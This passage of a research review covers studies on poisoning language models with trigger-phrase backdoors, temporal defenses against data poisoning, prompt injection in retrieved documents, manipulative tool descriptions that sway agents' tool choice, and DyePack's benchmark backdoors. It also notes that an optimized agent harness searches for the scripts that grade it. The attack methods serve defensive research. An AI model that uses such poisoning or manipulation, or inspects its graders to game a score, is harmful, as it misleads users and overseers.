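In language models, too, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100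 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data. The researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe.

For a fixed n, the conjecture's ceiling of N/n rises with the size of the training set, but the number of documents the attacker needed did not rise. This comparison is an inference, not a finding of Souly and colleagues. The results are consistent with the conjecture, which limits the best possible defense, because these models had no defense. But they suggest that adding clean data will not by itself provide the robustness that the ceiling allows.

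### Limiting the attacker's time

The limits described so far are all based on the number of poisoned samples, which attackers can often increase easily. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi propose measuring attacks by time instead, since a spammer can open any number of accounts at once but cannot backdate them.

They use two measures, both of which count the first and last periods in full:

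- **Earliness** is the time from the earliest poisoned sample to the end of data collection. If collection ends in December and the poison starts in November, the earliness is two months.
- **Duration** is the time from the earliest poisoned sample to the latest. An attack that runs from March through May has a duration of three months.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier on recent data at the end of each period, and the latest k classifiers vote. Suppose k is five and all five classify a message as spam. An attack with an earliness of two periods can affect only the two newest classifiers, however many samples it poisons, so "spam" still wins by at least 3–2. With an earliness of three, the attacker may control three of the five votes, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

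For attacks of limited duration, the defense's strength also depends on how much data each classifier uses. An attack that lasts two periods reaches at most two classifiers if each trains on a single period, but it can reach three if each trains on two, which is enough to outvote the remaining two. A company that already updates its model regularly needs little extra training to use the defense, because it already has the older classifiers.

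Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from the 71 months between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 news categories. They used the first 36 months only for training, then classified each later month's headlines, 91,329 in total, with models trained on earlier months.

Without voting, a classifier trained on only the latest month was most accurate, at 54.09%. Training on the latest twelve months lowered accuracy slightly, to 53.15%, because the news changes. Accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, although it rose for some slower-moving topics, such as travel. Having 24 monthly classifiers vote lowered accuracy only a little. A sizable share of predictions then had guarantees against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, though even a unanimous vote could not extend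 a guarantee beyond 12 months.

All of this assumes that attackers cannot set timestamps directly. They may choose when to post, or block someone else's upload and submit it again later, but a poisoned sample cannot carry a date from before the attack began. The assumption is reasonable for HuffPost headlines, which the publisher dates. It is also reasonable for a company that records when data first reaches its own servers, unless the attacker can break into those records.

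It is much weaker for data from the open web. A website's owner can put any date on a page, or replace an old page's text without changing its date. Backdated poison cannot alter a classifier that the defender trained last year and kept, but it can reach every classifier if the defender trains them all from a fresh download. Dating each sample by when the collector first saw it prevents this forgery, but then everything in a single download gets the same date, and there are no separate periods to vote over.

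Accurate timestamps also cannot stop an attacker who keeps poisoning data for long enough. If 24 classifiers each train on one month of data, thirteen months of steady poisoning can be enough to control the majority, so the defender has about a year to find and remove the poison.

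## What has Wang done on AI agents?

The 2024 proposal was about data poisoning, but the three studies in Wang's dissertation concern the documents an agent reads, the tools it picks and the benchmark scores people use to judge it. The threat is still text that someone else controls, but only the benchmark study offers a mathematical guarantee.

### Cross-checking documents

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer a question. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can try to change the answer by planting an instruction for the model to follow (prompt injection) or false information (knowledge corruption).

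Wang was first author of *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025), which tested a defense that changes only the prompt. The prompt contains numbered documents and a few worked examples, in which the model lists the relevant documents, then the reliable ones among them, before answering. The instructions define the most reliable document as the one that most of the others support. One example asks for the next number in a code sequence. One document gives 11 and two give 10, so the model's written reasoning keeps the two that agree.

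The tests covered 18 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 100 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions and RealTime QA. Each question came with ten passages from a Google search, and the attacker controlled the last one. On Natural Questions, prompt injection cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 60% to 3%. With the defensive prompt, its accuracy under this attack was 50%, and the share of responses containing the attacker's answer fell from 91% to 20%. Across all 18 models, the defensive prompt raised accuracy under the more damaging of the two attacks by an average of 27.5 percentage points on Natural Questions and 19.9 on RealTime QA, and it hardly changed accuracy without an attack.

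Most of the gain came from models that were easy to fool. Under attack on Natural Questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right at least 60% of the time with both the ordinary prompt and the defensive one. On RealTime QA, the defense lowered the older Claude 3 Sonnet's worst-case accuracy from 65% to 58%, although with only 100 questions the gap could be chance. The scoring is also lenient, since a response counts as correct if it mentions the right answer anywhere, even alongside the attacker's. Under prompt injection, 58% of Llama-3-8B's responses with the defense contained the correct answer and 43% contained the attacker's, so at least one must have contained both.

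Like the voting defenses against data poisoning, the method relies on an honest majority. In those defenses a program counts the votes, but here the model itself judges which documents agree while reading the attacker's text, so the method cannot be certified. Xiang and colleagues had already built a certified defense for retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues reused its questions, passages and attack code, but compared their prompt only with ordinary prompting. They did not test an attacker who controls most of the ten passages.

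Newer evidence suggests that noticing a problem is not enough to stop a model from using a bad result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results 14 models received from a web search, a second language model or a program that runs code. The models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some questioned the result or even stated the correct answer in their written reasoning. Cross-checking also requires more than one result, and a program that runs code usually returns only one.

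### Choosing between tools

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, such as two weather services. Under the usual protocols, the model receives only each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description written by its developer. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025), also titled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, measured how much the description alone can influence the model's choice. Wang is second of eight authors and shares equal credit with Kazem Faghih and Yize Cheng.

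Faghih and colleagues took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool that differed only in its description. The order of the tools strongly affected the results. Even when the descriptions were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so they ran every test in both orders.

Adding one self-promotional sentence to a tool's description made both GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 (75.6% against 6.2%) and 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. In a wider test on ten models, however, the combined edits were less effective than the single sentence. They averaged 56.3% usage against 18.3% for the original description, while the single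 sentence averaged 81.8% against 7.3%.

The single sentence had the largest effect on o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. It chose the promoted tool in 87.2% of cases and never used the original correctly. It also showed an unusually strong preference for tools described as trusted by a well-known company, which led Faghih and colleagues to suggest that reasoning may amplify such biases. This is only one model, but the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning will help everywhere because it helped in the study of documents.

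The edits did no harm in these tests because the two tools were identical. GPT-4.1 completed about 80% of the requests whichever tool it preferred. In practice, the promoted tool might be slower, more expensive or malicious. The experiments do not show how much worse a tool could be and still be chosen for its description.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to ignore flattering language would solve the problem, since nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralized system. A developer could poison this record by running many agents that report good results.

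### Marking a benchmark to catch cheating

Developers often compare models on public benchmarks, and a model that has trained on the test questions gets a misleadingly high score. This can happen by accident, because benchmarks end up in the web pages that developers collect for training. In one demonstration, training Llama-2-7B just once on part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark raised its accuracy on those questions from 16.1% to 47.5%.

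*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data poisoning to detect models that have trained on a benchmark. Wang is the second of four authors and shares equal credit with Cheng. The name comes from the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. Before publishing a benchmark, its creators add questions that contain a particular phrase and label them all with the same answer, whether or not it is right. A model that trains on the benchmark tends to learn the link between the phrase and the answer.

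A single phrase is weak evidence. On a benchmark with ten answer options, a model that always picks the same option when unsure has a 10% chance of matching the marked answer by luck. Among 1,000 models that had not trained on the benchmark, a test using one phrase would falsely flag 100 on average.

DyePack therefore uses several phrases and draws the answer for each one at random. To check a model, the benchmark's creators find the option it picks most often for each phrase and count how many match the drawn answers. If the model never trained on the benchmark, its most frequent picks cannot depend on the draw, so each has exactly a 1 in 10 chance of matching, independently of the others, even if the model answers "A" to everything.

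With eight phrases, the chance that an innocent model matches all eight is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. There are eight ways to match exactly seven, so the chance of at least seven matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or about one in 1.4 million. In general, for B phrases and K possible answers, the chance of at least τ matches is the sum, over every i from τ to B, of

C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

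where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. The benchmark's creators can calculate this before they accuse anyone, and they need only the model's answers, without access to its internals or training data.

To test detection, Cheng and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on marked benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro with eight phrases, four of the contaminated models matched all eight and the fifth matched seven. No clean model matched more than one. The method also worked on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests where the marked answers were ten ways of beginning a response, though Llama-2-7B matched only four of eight phrases there. By the formula, a clean model would do that 0.5% of the time (the paper's table gives 5.02%, apparently a misplaced decimal point).

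The guarantee covers false accusations but not missed cases. A developer who recognizes the marked questions can delete them, and one who suspects a backdoor can try to train it away. Cheng and colleagues accept this, arguing that the extra effort is a deterrent. The method also doesn't work for benchmarks already released without marks.

### RELAI

Feizi launched RELAI in October 2024 as a company for making AI more reliable. At launch, it presented tools that check chatbots' answers for invented facts during a conversation (RELAI, 2024). The company has since turned to AI agents, and Wang was publishing with a RELAI affiliation by September 2025.

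RELAI's about page lists Wang as Head of AI, and no source gives a newer title, but the page is out of date for two colleagues. It lists Feizi as chief executive, while the program entry for Feizi's talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists Feizi as chief scientific officer. It also lists Priyatham Kattakinda as Technical Lead, but Kattakinda reports being promoted to Head of Engineering in 2026. Wang was still at RELAI in July 2026, when the company's latest study appeared.

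On June 10, 2026, RELAI announced $6.9 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Relai raises $6.9M to enable verifiable and continuous learning for AI agents* (2026). The venture capital firm .406 Ventures led a $5.4 million round, and Non sibi Ventures and Tedco had led an earlier $1.5 million round. RELAI's product turns an agent's failures into test situations that can be replayed, and looks for the smallest change that fixes each one. It checks every proposed change against earlier situations so that fixing one failure does not cause another. Feizi told SiliconANGLE that one financial services agent's score had risen from 39% to 80% and a healthcare agent's from 62% to 96%. These are the company's own figures, given without details of the tests.

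### Maestro

*Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) optimizes an agent's structure and its settings together. Companies usually improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, but better instructions may not be enough if the agent has no way to remember what it has already done.

Maestro treats an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model, a search or a calculation, and the connections determine which information passes from one step to the next. The agent also has settings, which include the prompts, the choice of model and the number of documents to retrieve. Maestro first looks for better settings while keeping the graph fixed, then tries small changes to the graph, such as adding a step, while keeping the settings fixed, and continues to alternate between the two. It uses written criticism of the agent's past runs as well as scores, and accepts a new graph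 only if its estimated score is good enough compared with the old one's.

The clearest example is an agent that interviews customers about their finances and has to cover five topics. The original version completed 1 of 50 simulated interviews (2%). Better settings raised the completion rate to 66%, and changing the graph raised it to 92%. The main change was to give the model a list of finished topics at every turn.

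Wang and colleagues compared Maestro with published results for GEPA, a leading method for optimizing prompts, on two public benchmarks, HotpotQA and IFBench. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A rollout is one trial run of the agent during optimization.

| Method | HotpotQA score | Rollouts | IFBench score | Rollouts |
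|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA (best version) | 69.00% | 6,438 | 55.95% | 678 at its peak |
| Maestro, prompts only | 70.33% | 240 | 56.12% | 700 |
| Maestro, prompts and graph | 72.33% | 2,220 | 59.18% | 900 |

Maestro's saving in rollouts on HotpotQA is more impressive than its gain in accuracy. On the 300 test questions, Maestro's score of 70.33% is only four more correct answers than GEPA's 69.00%, and its score of 72.33% is ten more. On IFBench, part of the improvement comes from an added step that checks the response and requests another rewrite if necessary, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues published the optimized prompts and graphs but kept the technical details of the search proprietary, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

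### Can an agent keep improving?

A company that deploys an agent will want to improve it again whenever new failures appear. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether a second round of optimization builds on the first or undoes it. They left the language model, GPT-5.5, unchanged and optimized the agent harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.

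The study compares three optimizers, two of them from outside RELAI. GEPA rewrites only the prompt, and Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the harness's code. RELAI's method, Verifiable Continual Learning, can change any part of the harness, but during its search it rejects changes that break something the agent could already do.

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. In the first phase, each optimizer had 200 rollouts to improve the same starting agent on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents on all 22 before optimizing further. In the second phase, each optimizer had another 200 rollouts, this time on all 22 tasks. The researchers ran each task twice in every test, so the percentages correspond to the following numbers of successful trials.

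| Agent | First 12 tasks, after phase 1 (24 trials) | All 22 tasks, after phase 1 (44 trials) | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 (44 trials) | Lifelong average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 (62.5%) | 25 (56.8%) | 25 (56.8%) | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 24 (54.5%) | 32 (72.7%) | 66.0% |
| Meta Harness | 16 (66.7%) | 30 (68.2%) | 26 (59.1%) | 64.6% |
| RELAI | 19 (79.2%) | 32 (72.7%) | 34 (77.3%) | 76.4% |

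The lifelong average is the mean of the three percentages. RELAI's method leads in every column, but several of the gaps are tiny. It ended with only two more successful trials than GEPA, and GEPA fell "below baseline" on the expanded set by one success, 24 against 25. The nine-trial lead over the starting agent is harder to attribute to luck. However, two attempts at the same task are likely to have the same outcome, so 44 trials are weaker evidence than 44 separate tasks would be.

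Wang and colleagues also say in one summary that only RELAI's method showed positive transfer to unseen tasks. Their table contradicts this, since Meta Harness scored 68.2% on the expanded set and the starting agent scored 56.8%. Subtracting the results for the first 12 tasks shows that, on the 10 new tasks alone, Meta Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, RELAI's method in 13, the starting agent in 10 and GEPA in 7.

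Meta Harness's performance dropped only in the second phase, when every new version it produced was worse than the one it already had. The evaluation still replaced the old version with one of these. Keeping the old version would have given Meta Harness a lifelong average of 67.7%, higher than GEPA's but still well below RELAI's.

The researchers built the winning method and work for the company that sells it. However, they used every hard task with a time limit of 15 or 30 minutes, which limited their freedom to choose favorable ones. They also released the optimized agents, which show much of how each method got its score. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, with lessons that name individual tasks and give exact file paths, which helps explain why its first-round gains did not carry over. RELAI's changes name no tasks, but they include a search for the scripts that grade the agent's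 work, so that the agent can check what those scripts will require. This may be useful in software projects that have their own tests, but less so in jobs without tests.

Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI's result to checking during the search for regressions, or newly broken tasks. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because RELAI's method could also change more parts of the harness than the other two methods could. Meta Harness did as well as RELAI's method on the new tasks without such a check. Running RELAI's method with the check switched off would test the explanation more directly.

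The study also gave all three optimizers tasks they could repeat at will, with reliable automatic grading. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company often has only a record of one failed run and an incomplete idea of what went wrong. RELAI's product is supposed to turn such records into situations it can replay and grade, but the study used ready-made tasks, so it did not test that step.
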